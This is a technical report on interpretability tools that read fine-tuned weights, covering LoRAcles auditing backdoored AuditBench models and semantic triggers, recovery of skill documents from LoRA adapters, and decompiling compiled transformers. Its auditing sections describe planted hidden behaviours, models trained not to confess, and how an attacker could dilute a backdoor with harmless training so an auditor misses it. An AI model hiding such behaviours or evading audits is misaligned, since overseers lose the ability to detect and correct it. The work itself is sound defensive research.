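The 56.0% may be inflated. Sonnet 4.6 also graded the test, so the LoRAcle may have learned what this judge accepts. ceselder chose the version trained for 24 cycles because of its test scores, which favours lucky results. Loose descriptions of the true behaviours may also have raised the score. In the card for the version with varying ranks, ceselder warns that such descriptions raise scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. If they raised the 56.0% by a factor of 2.5, the score with stricter descriptions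 would be about 22%, only slightly above WaXup's.

The card for the April version also gives separate scores for the four groups of AuditBench models, apparently on a stricter measure than "at least one right answer". The LoRAcle scored 50.0% on the models that combined synthetic documents with KTO. On the same group, the plain introspection adapter identified the behaviour in only 8.2% of answers. Training a model not to describe itself seems to offer less protection against an interpreter that never prompts it. The two KTO groups were still the hardest for the LoRAcle, which scored 42.9% on the KTO models trained on transcripts, compared with 57.1% and 71.4% on the two SFT groups.

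Part of the difficulty may be that 16 directions per matrix don't capture the whole change. Boëlle and colleagues report that AuditBench's training against confession used rank 64 for SFT and 128 for KTO. ceselder tested the version with varying ranks on AuditBench using different numbers of directions. With one direction per matrix, it found the behaviour in at least one answer for 8.9% of the models. This rose to 28.6% with eight directions and 42.9% with 48, although this version had never trained with more than 32, then fell to 32.1% with 64. These scores are quite noisy. With 32 directions, this test gave 35.7%, while another evaluation of the same version, in the format used during training, gave the 48.2% in the table.

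### Better adapters from personas

The persona adapters in the table show that the quality of the training adapters matters as well as their number. For each of about 11,000 invented personas, the developers had Qwen3-14B answer prompts with the persona's description in its instructions. They then trained an adapter to make the model respond as that persona without the description.

The usual method is to train the adapter on the text of the answers. In *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k*, ceselder instead recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position and trained the adapter to match them. These probabilities show how likely the alternatives to each chosen token were, which the text does not, so each adapter probably captures its persona more fully.

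| Persona adapters | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59.4% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | | 70.1% |
| 11,000 | 52.3% | 72.8% |

The percentages are the shares of AuditBench models for which the LoRAcle gave at least one right answer. With text alone, the score with 11,000 personas was about the same as with none (51.8%). With probabilities, the first 1,000 personas raised the score by 15 points, and the next 10,000 added about 6. The middle figure is from *LoRAcle KL-distill N5k*.

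These adapters have planted behaviours, so this part of the training is closer to DIT than to learning from web pages. Other versions seem to have used planted behaviours too. A released dataset called *Loracle* pairs better and worse answers about models with backdoors, including one that turns its responses into courtroom scenes. Web documents make up most of the training data, but they don't account for the best scores by themselves.

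### Semantic triggers and subliminal learning

DIT adapters failed to produce any of the trigger codes, and the reports from Shenoy and colleagues' adapter never mentioned the cipher. De Schamphelaere and colleagues describe LoRAcles as the first tools with non-trivial success at putting semantic triggers into words. A semantic trigger activates a backdoor based on the meaning of the input, such as the year being 2028, rather than an arbitrary string, such as "abc123" at the end of the prompt. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who give these examples, had earlier tried to recover semantic triggers from a model's internals when the harmful action was already known.

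The April version of the LoRAcle gave four answers about each of 20 backdoored models that were new to it. It named the trigger at least once for 12 of them, and 30% of all its answers were right. The backdoors come from the collection Shenoy and colleagues made to train introspection adapters.

A semantic trigger should be easier to read from weights than an arbitrary code such as 432, because the base model already has directions for concepts like spelling correction or a future date but not for the code. A fine-tuned matrix that responds to one of these concepts is likely to have an input direction close to the base model's direction for it.

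The skill seems fragile, though. After five more cycles of reinforcement learning, the LoRAcle named the trigger for only 7 of the 20 models, so ceselder released the earlier version.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also report that LoRAcles can detect subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated text. Suppose researchers give a model a preference for owls and have it generate long lists of numbers. If they fine-tune another copy of the same base model on these lists, it also develops a preference for owls. Someone inspecting the training data would see only numbers, but the weight change must encode the preference.

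This is a hard case for the LoRAcle's training method, because a language model that labeled such an adapter from the adapter's training data would describe lists of numbers and miss the owl trait. If the LoRAcle detects the trait anyway, it has learned something about weight changes beyond the topics of documents.

### Full-parameter fine-tunes and other base models

The same software can process a full-parameter fine-tune. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights and keeps the 16 strongest directions of each matrix's diff. A full diff can have thousands of directions per matrix, so this works only to the extent that those 16 contain the important changes. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that LoRAcles can describe some behaviours learned in such fine-tunes.

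Mixture-of-experts models need an extra step because each layer contains many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts. Qwen3-Coder-30B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Giving the LoRAcle separate directions for every expert would make the input far too long. Averaging the experts' changes makes them cancel out, which weakens the signal about a hundredfold. The developers instead compute the directions as if all the experts' changes were stacked into one large matrix, which keeps the input at seven sets of directions per layer.

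De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained LoRAcles for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-14B. Another Hugging Face account, loracles-interpretability, hosts a Llama version trained without reinforcement learning. Each base model needs its own LoRAcle and its own set of training adapters.

A LoRAcle can fail on an unfamiliar kind of adapter even when it was trained on the same base model. *LoL LoRAcle v1*, by ceselder, tested a Qwen3-14B LoRAcle on adapters for ordinary language tasks. Its average loss on the answers was 4.09, equivalent to a probability of less than 2% per correct token. After further training on 1,130 such adapters, its loss on 40 new ones fell to 1.32, or about 27% per token. Some of this improvement may come from learning the style of the answers, but an auditor with an unusual kind of adapter shouldn't assume that an existing LoRAcle can read it.

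### From 2,500 to 100,000 adapters

According to De Schamphelaere and colleagues, performance improves smoothly with the number of training adapters up to 100,000, but the method may need refinement beyond that point. *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* gives the results of a smaller test on Qwen3-14B. Each score is the share of all answers that were correct, and the last column averages four test sets, including the two shown.

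| Training adapters | Training steps | AuditBench | Triggers | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 625 | 4.8% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| 5,000 | 1,250 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 11.4% |
| 7,500 | 1,875 | 7.1% | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 8.9% | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| 25,000 | 3,125 | 9.8% | 6.2% | 13.6% |

Ten times as many adapters raised the average by only 1.3 percentage points. The AuditBench score doubled from a very low level, and the number of AuditBench models with at least one right answer rose from 8 to 17 out of 56. The trigger score fell by more than half, but that test has only 20 models, so a few lucky answers can change the score a lot.

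The number of training steps also rose fivefold, so the extra adapters may not have caused all of the improvement. In these tests, changing the kind of training made a much larger difference than adding web documents. The persona adapters alone raised the share of AuditBench models with a right answer by 21 points.

Training so many adapters is fairly cheap by the standards of AI research. Goel and colleagues paid about 2 cents for each of their Qwen3-8B adapters. If cost is proportional to the base model's size, 100,000 similar adapters would cost around $3,500 for Qwen3-14B and $17,500 for Llama-3.3-70B. These estimates are rough because LoRAcle adapters have higher ranks and train on different amounts of text. The estimates also exclude the cost of writing the questions and answers.

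The adapters also need a lot of storage. The 4,480 vectors for one Qwen3-14B adapter take up about 46 megabytes, so 100,000 adapters need 4.6 terabytes. Training the interpreter is less demanding, and the Qwen3-Coder-30B version needed only one B200 graphics processor. The persona adapters probably took the most resources per adapter, because each required about 512 conversations, which came to about 5.5 million across all of them.

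### Invented details and missed changes

De Schamphelaere and colleagues name two main limits. LoRAcles are prone to hallucination, and they report only the most prominent changes in behaviour.

The invented details tend to be specifics such as names and places. The Qwen3-Coder-30B version usually gets the subject and tone of the training data right but may attach a fact to the wrong person or place, for instance by describing the correct event with the wrong name. Its developers advise users to treat the answers as summaries of topics and behaviours. The Olmo version correctly recognised an adapter trained on text about stone-crushing machinery and mentioned granite and several types of crusher, but ceselder warns that it can also get specific names wrong. The missing links between input and output directions could contribute to these errors, since a fact consists of this kind of link. Nobody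 seems to have tested whether supplying both directions would help.

The second limit, which is more serious for an audit, is that a LoRAcle may miss a hidden behaviour that is only a small part of what the training changed. In AuditBench models, which are narrow fine-tunes, it is a large part. The customer service assistant from the opening example would have learned a company's products, its policies and a polite tone, and a LoRAcle would most likely report those. If the developer had also trained the model to recommend an unsafe product on rare occasions, the directions for that behaviour might be too weak to rank among the first 16, or the interpreter might receive them and still describe only the main change. An attacker could deliberately make this more likely by adding plenty of harmless training.

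LoRAcles can miss harmful changes even when they are broad. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave in many unrelated situations. ceselder reports that the LoRAcle trained with 11,000 persona adapters failed to detect this in a test model, as had every earlier LoRAcle with similar training.

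## Recovering a written skill document from a LoRA adapter

A LoRAcle can name the topic of an adapter's training data but leave out most of the content. In *From LoRA to Language* (November 2026), Swadha and colleagues study a task in which such omissions are easy to count. They start with adapters made from written instructions and try to recover the instructions from the adapter and its base model. Some of their methods read the adapter's weights and others run the adapter, so the results also compare the two approaches.

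### How a document becomes an adapter

The documents are agent skills, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) defines as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an AI agent can load when a task needs them. A skill's main file might explain how to review code or analyse recorded network traffic. Agents normally keep this text in the prompt, where it takes up space at every step, so several groups have tried to convert skills into LoRA adapters.

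*LatentSkill* (2026) uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to turn a skill document into a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-8B. In the first stage of training, on about 171,000 documents, the model with the adapter has to reproduce the document when given a short request. In half of the examples, the hypernetwork receives only the beginning of the document and the model has to complete it. The second stage trains the model to act like an expert agent in recorded tasks. On ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the model scored 21.4 and 13.4 percentage points higher on two test sets with the adapters than with the same skills in its prompt.

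Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) also begin with reconstruction in *Parametric Skills*, giving extra weight to code, procedures and instructions. Zhang and Qi (2026) skip this stage in *Skill-to-LoRA*. They have a model answer invented requests with the skill document in its prompt, then train an adapter to give the same answers without the document. The document itself is never a training target, although the answers may paraphrase some of its rules.

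Swadha and colleagues distinguish recitation adapters, which are trained to print their document, from behavioural adapters, which are trained only on answers. A reader only has to extract the text stored in a recitation adapter, but it has to infer a behavioural adapter's instructions from their effects. LatentSkill's adapters are closer to recitation adapters because its hypernetwork first learned to store documents.

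### Scoring a recovered document

Before testing any method, the researchers make a fixed list of the key instructions in each original document. A judge model then decides whether the recovered document states each instruction fully, states it partly, omits it or contradicts it. The coverage score is

coverage = (F + P/2) / m

where m is the number of instructions on the list, F is the number stated fully and P is the number stated partly. If a document has 20 key instructions and the recovered version states 7 fully and 4 partly, its coverage is (7 + 2)/20, or 45%. In practice, the judge gives a probability for each verdict, and the score is the expected value.

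A long document could get high coverage by including a lot of plausible advice, so the researchers also split each recovered document into separate instructions and measure the share that the original doesn't support.

The wrong-adapter control gives each method another skill's adapter but still scores the result against the original document, so coverage should fall to nearly zero. Another comparison uses the adapter to retrieve the most similar document from the training set and scores that document instead of writing a new one.

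The absolute scores are uncertain because no humans labelled any answers. A second judge scored every method 7 to 21 points higher and agreed with the first on only 272 of 485 verdicts. In a check of 12 disagreements, the second judge was too lenient in about 10. For example, it accepted "cherry-pick supporting data" as stating the instruction to avoid cherry-picking. Both judges gave the highest scores to the methods that run the adapter.

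### Reading the numbers: soft prompts, keywords and retrieved lines

The researchers trained their readers on about 11,000 documents and the adapters that LatentSkill's hypernetwork made from them. They tested the readers on 37 other skills.

One approach feeds the complete adapter to a transformer called the encoder, which produces a short soft prompt (vectors in place of words). A second language model, the writer, receives the soft prompt and writes the document. The researchers trained the two together and tried five variants, with writers based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

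The other approach looks for words in the weights. This is difficult at first because adapters for different skills are very similar. Across 20 test adapters, the average cosine between the weight changes for two skills was 0.88, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Much of what they share may make the model produce a skill document, whatever the topic.

The researchers therefore subtract the average of the adapters from each one. The remainders hold only 11.6% of the total squared size of the changes, but they are almost unrelated to each other. The researchers then use the base model's output layer to find the words favoured by the output directions of the 72 matrix changes that write to the residual stream. Of the top 40 words for an adapter, 73% appear in its own document, compared with 11% in the other test documents. Without subtracting the average, the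 figures are 40% and 8%.

Keywords don't show what the instructions are, so the researchers also trained a small network to retrieve the 30 most relevant lines from a bank of 208,995 taken from training documents. The retrieved lines match 24.6% of the instructions in the original document, compared with 0.2% when the network receives a wrong adapter. A writer then turns the keywords, with or without the retrieved lines, into a document. The soft-prompt writer also receives the keywords and lines.

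### Running the adapter: the Executing Writer

The Executing Writer works like DIT, and the change it describes is the skill adapter. The added adapter has rank 16 and is trained to produce a whole document, whereas DIT's was trained to produce a topic or headline.

One version receives only the request to write the document. The other also receives the keywords and retrieved lines, except any lines from the document itself. The version with text was trained and tested on adapters from the first stage of LatentSkill's training, and the version without text on adapters from the second stage, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much the text helps.

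| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter | Unsupported instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a similar document | 26.9% | | 66% |
| Writer with keywords | 16.1% | 3.3% | |
| Writer with keywords and lines | 22.3% | 1.6% | 54% |
| Soft prompt, 4B writer | 22.7% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Soft prompt, 8B writer | 20.9% | 23.1% | 55% |
| Executing Writer with text | 43.7% | 1.3% | 39% |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | 38.7% | 1.5% | 39% |

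The 4B writer probably gets its 22.7% score from the keywords and lines rather than from the soft prompt. In the wrong-adapter control, it does just as well with a soft prompt from another skill's adapter, while the keywords and lines apparently still come from the right one. A writer that receives the same text and no soft prompt scores 22.3%.

When the adapter and the text conflict, the Executing Writer instead follows the adapter and ignores the text. It scores only 1.3% with a wrong adapter and the right text.

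Seven of the test skills have near-copies in the training documents. On the other 30, the retrieved documents' coverage falls to 15.3%. The Executing Writer still scores 39.9% with text and 37.3% without it.

For example, the adapter-only version recovered a document with 68% coverage for a skill about Zustand, a programming library. The document kept the structure and most of the code but misnamed an imported function and dropped one method. For a skill about animations, the recovered document had 27% coverage. It reworded the steps, added a tier of requirements, and was almost twice as long as the original.

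Even partial recovery weakens one of LatentSkill's claimed advantages, which is that an adapter exposes less of a skill than readable text in a prompt does. Someone with the adapter and the base model could recover roughly two fifths of the key instructions, although they would also get many invented ones.

### The adapter gap

Coverage depends on a judge. Swadha and colleagues also measure directly how much the right adapter helps a reader predict the original document. They call this the adapter gap:

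G = (1/|s|) × average of [log P(s | x, Δ) − log P(s | x, Δ′)]

Here s is the document, |s| is its length in tokens, and x is the rest of the reader's input. Δ is the document's own adapter and Δ′ is another skill's. P is the probability the reader assigns to the whole document. The gap is the loss per token with the wrong adapter minus the loss per token with the right one, and it is zero if the reader ignores the adapter.

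The gap is calculated with natural logarithms, so it is in nats per token. Multiplying it by the number of tokens and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the gap in bits for a whole document. For a 1,000-token document, the soft prompt's gap of 0.001 is 1,000 × 0.001/0.693, or about 1.4 bits. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

| Reader | Loss, right adapter | Loss, wrong adapter | Gap | Bits per 1,000 tokens |
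|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 1.220 | 1.221 | 0.001 | about 1 |
| Keywords | 1.292 | 1.375 | 0.083 | about 120 |
| Keywords and lines | 1.271 | 1.398 | 0.127 | about 180 |
| Executing Writer with text | 0.289 | 3.934 | 3.645 | about 5,260 |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | 0.323 | 3.936 | 3.613 | about 5,210 |

The last two figures are high partly because a wrong adapter makes the Executing Writer confidently predict the wrong document. Compared with no skill adapter, the right one contributes about 2,000 bits per 1,000 tokens, which is still over ten times as much as any weight-only reader gets.

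### Identifying a skill without being able to write it

The low gap for the soft prompt is puzzling, because the weights clearly identify the skill. Given an adapter and 237 candidate documents, the retrieval network picked the right document for all 37 test skills. Choosing among 237 documents takes about 8 bits, but the soft prompt conveys only about one. Even the best of the five variants had a gap of only 0.006, or about 9 bits per 1,000 tokens, which is less than the 13.4 bits needed to name one of the 11,000 training skills.

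Retrieval is much easier than writing the document. A retrieval network only has to match an adapter to an existing document, so it can succeed by detecting the topic. A network that writes the document has to produce its particular commands, exceptions and file names, and detecting a topic such as network traffic isn't enough to do that.

The experiment's design probably explains part of the puzzle too. The writer already has the keywords and retrieved lines, which largely reveal the topic, so a soft prompt that only identified the skill would add little. The gap measures what the soft prompt adds to that text. It doesn't measure the total information in the weights, or even the total that the weight-only methods can extract, because the keywords and lines also come from the weights and provide about 180 bits.

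The soft prompt can carry more information in principle. When the researchers trained the same system on only eight skills, its loss fell to 0.000 with the right adapter and was 0.731 with a wrong one. With thousands of skills, the gap was only 0.002 to 0.003, even on documents from the training set. The system therefore hardly learned to use the adapters at all, whereas the plain introspection adapter memorised the training adapters and then failed on new ones. This may be because the text offered an easier way to reduce the loss.

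### Recitation and behavioural adapters

The Executing Writer does much better on adapters trained directly to recite their documents. The researchers made recitation adapters for 41 skills from SkillsBench, a public benchmark, and applied both versions of the writer without retraining them. The writers recovered 80 to 84% of the instructions in the documents' prose at rank 16, and 90 to 93% at rank 64. Rank 16 is enough to store the text, since all the adapters could reproduce their documents exactly, but a higher rank seems to make the text easier for the writer to extract.

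The researchers then made behavioural adapters for the same 41 skills. For each skill, the base model wrote about 240 requests and answered them with the document in its prompt. The adapter learned to give the same answers from the requests alone. From these adapters, the Executing Writer recovered only 1 to 2% of the prose instructions, less than the wrong-adapter control's 8.3%. The control's score reflects standard material that many documents share.

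The researchers wrote 323 tasks that require specific behaviours from the documents, to check whether the adapters had learned the skills. The base model scored 55.5% without a skill and 77.0% with the original document in its prompt. The table below gives the share of this 21.5-point gain restored by each rank-64 adapter or by the document recovered from it.

| Adapter type | Instructions recovered | Gain from the recovered document | Gain from the adapter itself |
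|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 90–93% | 85–91% | |
| Behavioural | 1–2% | −4 to 1% | 47% |

The behavioural adapter carries much of the skill, but the document written from it is useless. This matters for audits because people usually fine-tune a model on examples of what it should do, without training it to recite the instructions behind them.

The writer had trained only on adapters from document storage, so the failure could reflect its training data. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B, the researchers trained a writer on 45 behavioural adapters. It used the adapter, with a gap of about 0.7 nats per token, but began to memorise its training documents within 30 steps. On eight new skills, its coverage was 7.3%, compared with 1.2% when it was given a wrong adapter. These scores come from an automatic measure and aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The writer usually got the general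 area right but missed the specifics. For a skill about architecture diagrams, it wrote about an AI assistant for code review and documentation.

### An agent that compares the two models

Swadha and colleagues also tried a method that needs no trained reader. They let a Claude agent run the base model and the adapted model on practice tasks. The agent could compare the two models' actions, find the first step where they differed, and test drafts of a skill document on the base model.

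Most of these tests used ALFWorld, where a player has to find, clean, heat or move household objects. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, won 25.4% of the test games, and a LoRA trained on expert games raised this to 81.3%. In a single session, the agent wrote skills that raised the base model's success rate to 58.1% on average. This 32.7-point gain is about 58% of the LoRA's 55.9-point gain. The agent received no information about wins and could only check how closely the base model's actions, when given its draft, matched the adapted model's.

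The controls make this result weaker evidence that the agent read the adapter. An agent given an adapter for another task wrote skills that won 52.1% of games, and an agent given ten expert demonstrations and no adapter reached 58.8%. A stronger agent that could revise its skill over five rounds, using the number of games won, averaged 65.3% with the adapter and 67.3% without it. The LoRA had learned to play the household games competently, which a capable agent can mostly work out for itself.

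The adapter matters more when nobody could guess what it has learned.

| Task | What the adapter learned | Skill from right adapter | Skill from wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert Docker commands into configuration files | Arbitrary conventions | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Sort support tickets | An arbitrary rule | 87.3% | 64.5% |
| Calculate fees | An arithmetic rule | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Write in a house format | A format one can infer from the inputs | 90.8% | 89.3% |
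| Play ALFWorld | Expert household play | 58.1% | 52.1% |

Only the differences for Docker and ticket sorting exceed the statistical noise. The Docker adapter, for example, used a fixed project name that the agent had no other way to learn.

In another test, the researchers added arbitrary habits to the ALFWorld LoRA. One version typed "inventory" just before its winning action, and another typed "look" after first picking something up. The agent's skill document stated the correct habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the other version's habit. The base model rarely followed these instructions, and it both followed them and won in only 0.5% and 5.3% of games. It couldn't follow the rules reliably even when the researchers stated them outright. An auditor would still find the document's correct description of the habit useful.

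These habits appear in almost every game, so an agent that compares actions has many chances to notice them. A backdoor would be harder to find because the agent would first have to come across the trigger, as would the user of an activation oracle.

The researchers also looked for the habits inside the model. The words favoured by the weight changes did not identify the habits, because "inventory" and "look" also ranked first for the ordinary ALFWorld LoRA. The changes in activations were more specific. After the researchers subtracted the average change across the three LoRAs, "inventory" ranked first at layer 26 for the LoRA with that habit, but 447th and 5,113th for the other two. This result is promising, but it is not yet a working detector because they chose the layer after looking at the results.

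### What the comparison implies for weight readers

The comparison strongly favours running these particular adapters, but it is much weaker evidence that weight readers in general can't work. LatentSkill's hypernetwork had already learned to make the adapted model reproduce its document on request, so the Executing Writer mostly has to trigger an existing ability. A weight reader has to reconstruct the whole text from weights designed for the base model to use.

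Swadha and colleagues also trained on fewer adapters, about 11,000 compared with up to 100,000 in *LoRAcles*, but this probably isn't the main reason their soft prompt failed. The *LoRAcle* for Qwen3-Coder-30B trained on about 13,400 adapters and had a gap of about 0.88 nats per token. It receives each direction separately, whereas the soft-prompt encoder has to compress everything into a few vectors and learn how to represent it. The strength of the inserted vectors can also matter, as ceselder found with the Olmo version.

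These gaps are not directly comparable, because LoRAcles train on short questions and answers about an adapter's training data. Knowing the topic makes a large share of a short answer easier to predict, but only a small share of a long technical document. If a LoRAcle's answer has 100 tokens, a gap of 0.88 is about 127 bits in total, close to the keyword reader's total over 1,000 tokens. A LoRAcle could therefore identify topics well and still fail to recover a skill document. Swadha and colleagues didn't include a LoRAcle in their comparison.

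The paper's small experiment on behavioural adapters is another reason not to dismiss weight readers. On held-out skills, a list of words read from the weights had a coverage of 6.6%, compared with 7.3% for the Executing Writer, the trained writer that runs the adapter. The experiment had too few skills for this difference to be meaningful. So far, the Executing Writer has shown a large advantage only on adapters whose training involved storing a document.

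## Recovering source code from compiled transformers

Researchers can label an adapter because they choose what to teach it, but a whole network is much harder to label. In the blog post *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, Hannes Thurnherr could name only one trained transformer that anyone had fully described, a model for modular addition that took the researcher Neel Nanda weeks to analyse. Training an interpreter requires at least tens of thousands of labelled examples. Thurnherr and a group at Cambridge therefore generated random programs to serve as labels, compiled each one into a transformer, and trained an interpreter to recover the program from the weights.

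### RASP and Tracr

The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021. Each RASP operation corresponds roughly to a part of a transformer.

| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Marks the pairs of positions that meet a condition | Attention pattern |
| Aggregate | Averages a value over the marked positions | Attention head |
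| Selector width | Counts the marked positions | Attention head and feed-forward block |
| Map | Applies a function to the value at each position | Feed-forward block |
| Sequence map | Combines two values at each position | Feed-forward block |

*Tracr* (2023), by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a compiler for this language. Tracr works out every value each variable in a program could take, converts each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward block, and arranges these in layers. It also gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream.

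One of their examples computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The program has three steps:

1. Map each letter to 1 if it is "x" and to 0 otherwise. Call the result is_x.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Aggregate is_x over the selected positions.

| Input | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

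The compiled transformer has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, including one for each possible letter. The thirteenth holds is_x and the fourteenth holds the output. The first attention layer does nothing, because the program begins with a map but every Tracr model begins with attention. The first feed-forward block reads the number for the letter "x" and writes is_x. In the second attention layer, a head gives equal scores to the current letter and all earlier ones, so at "c" it averages the is_x values of the three letters (1, 0 and 0) and writes 0.33 to the fourteenth number. The last feed-forward block does nothing.

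Tracr's compiled weights are so regular that someone could write an ordinary program to turn them back into RASP. In *Inverse Tracr*, a Cambridge master's thesis, Baker (2023) argues that such a program would be useless on any transformer that Tracr hadn't compiled. A trained interpreter might work on other weights.

### Two trained decompilers

Baker generated about 900,000 random programs with up to 15 lines. The software flattens each weight matrix and cuts it into blocks of up to 512 weights. Each block becomes one input token, with labels for the type of matrix and how the network's layers are arranged. The interpreter uses the design of GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, but Baker trained it from scratch. It outputs the whole program in one pass.

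In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used about 533,000 shorter programs. They turned each weight matrix into one token, padded to a standard length and labelled with its shape, role, layer and head. Their interpreter is based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. An encoder processes the weights, and a decoder writes the program one token at a time, taking into account what it has already written.

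| | Baker | Thurnherr and Riesen |
|---|---|---|
| Training programs | about 900,000 | about 533,000 |
| Lines per program | up to 15 | 5 to 12 |
| Program tokens correct | 73% | |
| Programs exactly correct | 0.4% | 26% |
| Programs that behave correctly | | 73% |

The two figures of 73% measure different things. Baker's interpreter got 73% of tokens right but almost never a whole program. Errors add up quickly over a program, and Baker's scoring makes this worse, because if the interpreter misses one line, all the following lines count as wrong. In 73% of cases, Thurnherr and Riesen's interpreter wrote a program that did the same thing as the original, even if the code was different. For example, it might take the absolute value of a number where the original replaced negative numbers with zero. The two are equivalent if the number is a count, which can't be negative.

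Generating each token from the decoder's own earlier tokens seems to matter a lot for getting a consistent program. When Thurnherr and Riesen gave the decoder the correct earlier tokens instead, slightly more programs matched the original exactly (30%), but only 41% behaved correctly. A program can often define its variables in several orders, and a decoder that can't see its own earlier output may mix them, defining one variable twice and another not at all.

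The 73% may be somewhat too high, because the 1,000 test programs came from the same random generator as the training programs. In a sample of 10,000 programs from that generator, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, and about 5% had identical code. Some test programs therefore probably had close equivalents in the training set. However, Thurnherr found that the interpreter recovered more complex programs as well as trivial ones that return nothing.

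Neither project gives accuracy figures for each operation. Baker found maps the hardest to recover, because Tracr merges feed-forward blocks that can run in the same layer. In one case, the interpreter output a single map in place of four. Thurnherr's interpreter did better on operations common in the training data, but some operations were harder than their frequency would suggest.

Baker's supervisor, Lauro Langosco, continued this work with Baker and others in *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* (2024). They also trained interpreters to detect backdoors in image models, according to Atkinson's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024).

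### From compiled weights to trained ones

Thurnherr and Riesen don't expect their interpreter to work on ordinary transformers. Compiled weight matrices are mostly zeros, and the weights that encode the program form clear lines and triangles. Gradient descent produces dense matrices with no visible order. Trained models also represent more features than they have dimensions, so features have to share directions, which researchers call superposition. The thirteenth number in the compiled example always represents is_x, whereas one number in a trained model can contribute to many features, and each feature is spread over many numbers.

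Scale is another obstacle. Thurnherr and Riesen's interpreter has about a thousand times as many weights as the transformers it decompiles. At that ratio, an interpreter for Llama-3.1-8B would need about 8 trillion weights.

Lindner and colleagues make compiled models a little more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, which every layer uses to read from and write to the stream. They train only W, so that the compressed model matches the original's final output and the output of each layer. The letter-counting model works about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. Compressing it to 8 mostly keeps separate dimensions for the variables that matter, discards the letters other than "x", and makes the position markers share directions.

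Compression can also make the label wrong, because the source program may no longer describe exactly how the model works. One compressed model sorted numbers almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the compiled model's. The compiled model stores each number's target position by setting one of several entries to 1, while the compressed model seems to store it as the size of a single value.

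Baker tested interpreters on compressed models and on a third kind, which he calls natural models. These start from random weights, and all their weights are trained to imitate a compiled model's output at every layer. He trained a separate interpreter for each kind.

| Subject models | Number | Tokens correct | Programs at least 90% correct | Programs exactly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73.0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
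| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Natural | 71,000 | 60.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Baker considers 60% impressive for models trained from scratch. But the interpreter got at least half the tokens right for 89% of the natural models, compared with 95% of the compiled ones, even though it produced nearly correct programs far less often for the natural models. This suggests that many tokens are easy to guess from what programs usually look like. Running the interpreter with another model's weights, as in the wrong-adapter control, would show how many.

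Realistic weights may also not be the only reason accuracy fell, because the more realistic datasets were much smaller. Compiling a program took about 0.2 seconds, whereas training each compressed model took about 8 minutes. Baker's interpreters for compressed models overfitted badly, and shrinking them to 10 million weights reduced the overfitting but didn't eliminate it. Even the natural models are easier to decompile than ordinary ones in one respect, because their training forces them to follow the program's steps layer by layer.

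More realistic test models now exist, but there are too few to train an interpreter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a method from 2024 to convert Tracr models into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained transformers. The two public benchmarks it describes contain 121 and 86 programs.

### Decompiling trained transformers without an interpreter

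In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a small transformer as a program in their own version of RASP, then delete everything the program doesn't need. This is the most successful recent work on ordinary trained transformers, and it doesn't involve training an interpreter.

The rewriting step avoids the problem of shared directions by expressing everything in terms of tokens and positions. Let E be the model's embedding table, and let Q and K be the query and key matrices of a head in the first layer. The product

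EᵀQᵀKE

is a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Its entries are the part of the attention score that depends on which token is looking and which token it is looking at. Three similar tables cover the combinations that involve positions. If another model used different internal directions for the same computation, the differences would cancel in these products, much as G cancels in BA for a LoRA adapter.

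The resulting program is exact if the model's layer normalisation, which rescales activations, can be replaced by a fixed linear step. But it has a separate variable for every path through the layers, so the program for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter in a text has 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then use gradient descent to find which parts they can remove without changing the model's predictions, and replace the remaining tables with simple rules where possible. This leaves three lines for the letter model, which averages over all the letters, much like the compiled letter counter, and outputs the one with the largest share.

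The paper counts a decompilation as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the model, at every position that matters, on at least 90% of inputs. Success depended on whether the model had learned a general method. The models were trained on texts of up to about 50 tokens and tested on texts of up to 150.

| Tasks | Models that handled longer texts | Of these, decompiled | Other models | Of these, decompiled |
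|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The counts are for the best model on each task. Huang and colleagues regard the failures on models that can't handle longer texts as informative, since such models probably rely on many special cases that no short program describes. This explanation is less reassuring for an auditor, who can't choose to examine only models with simple algorithms.

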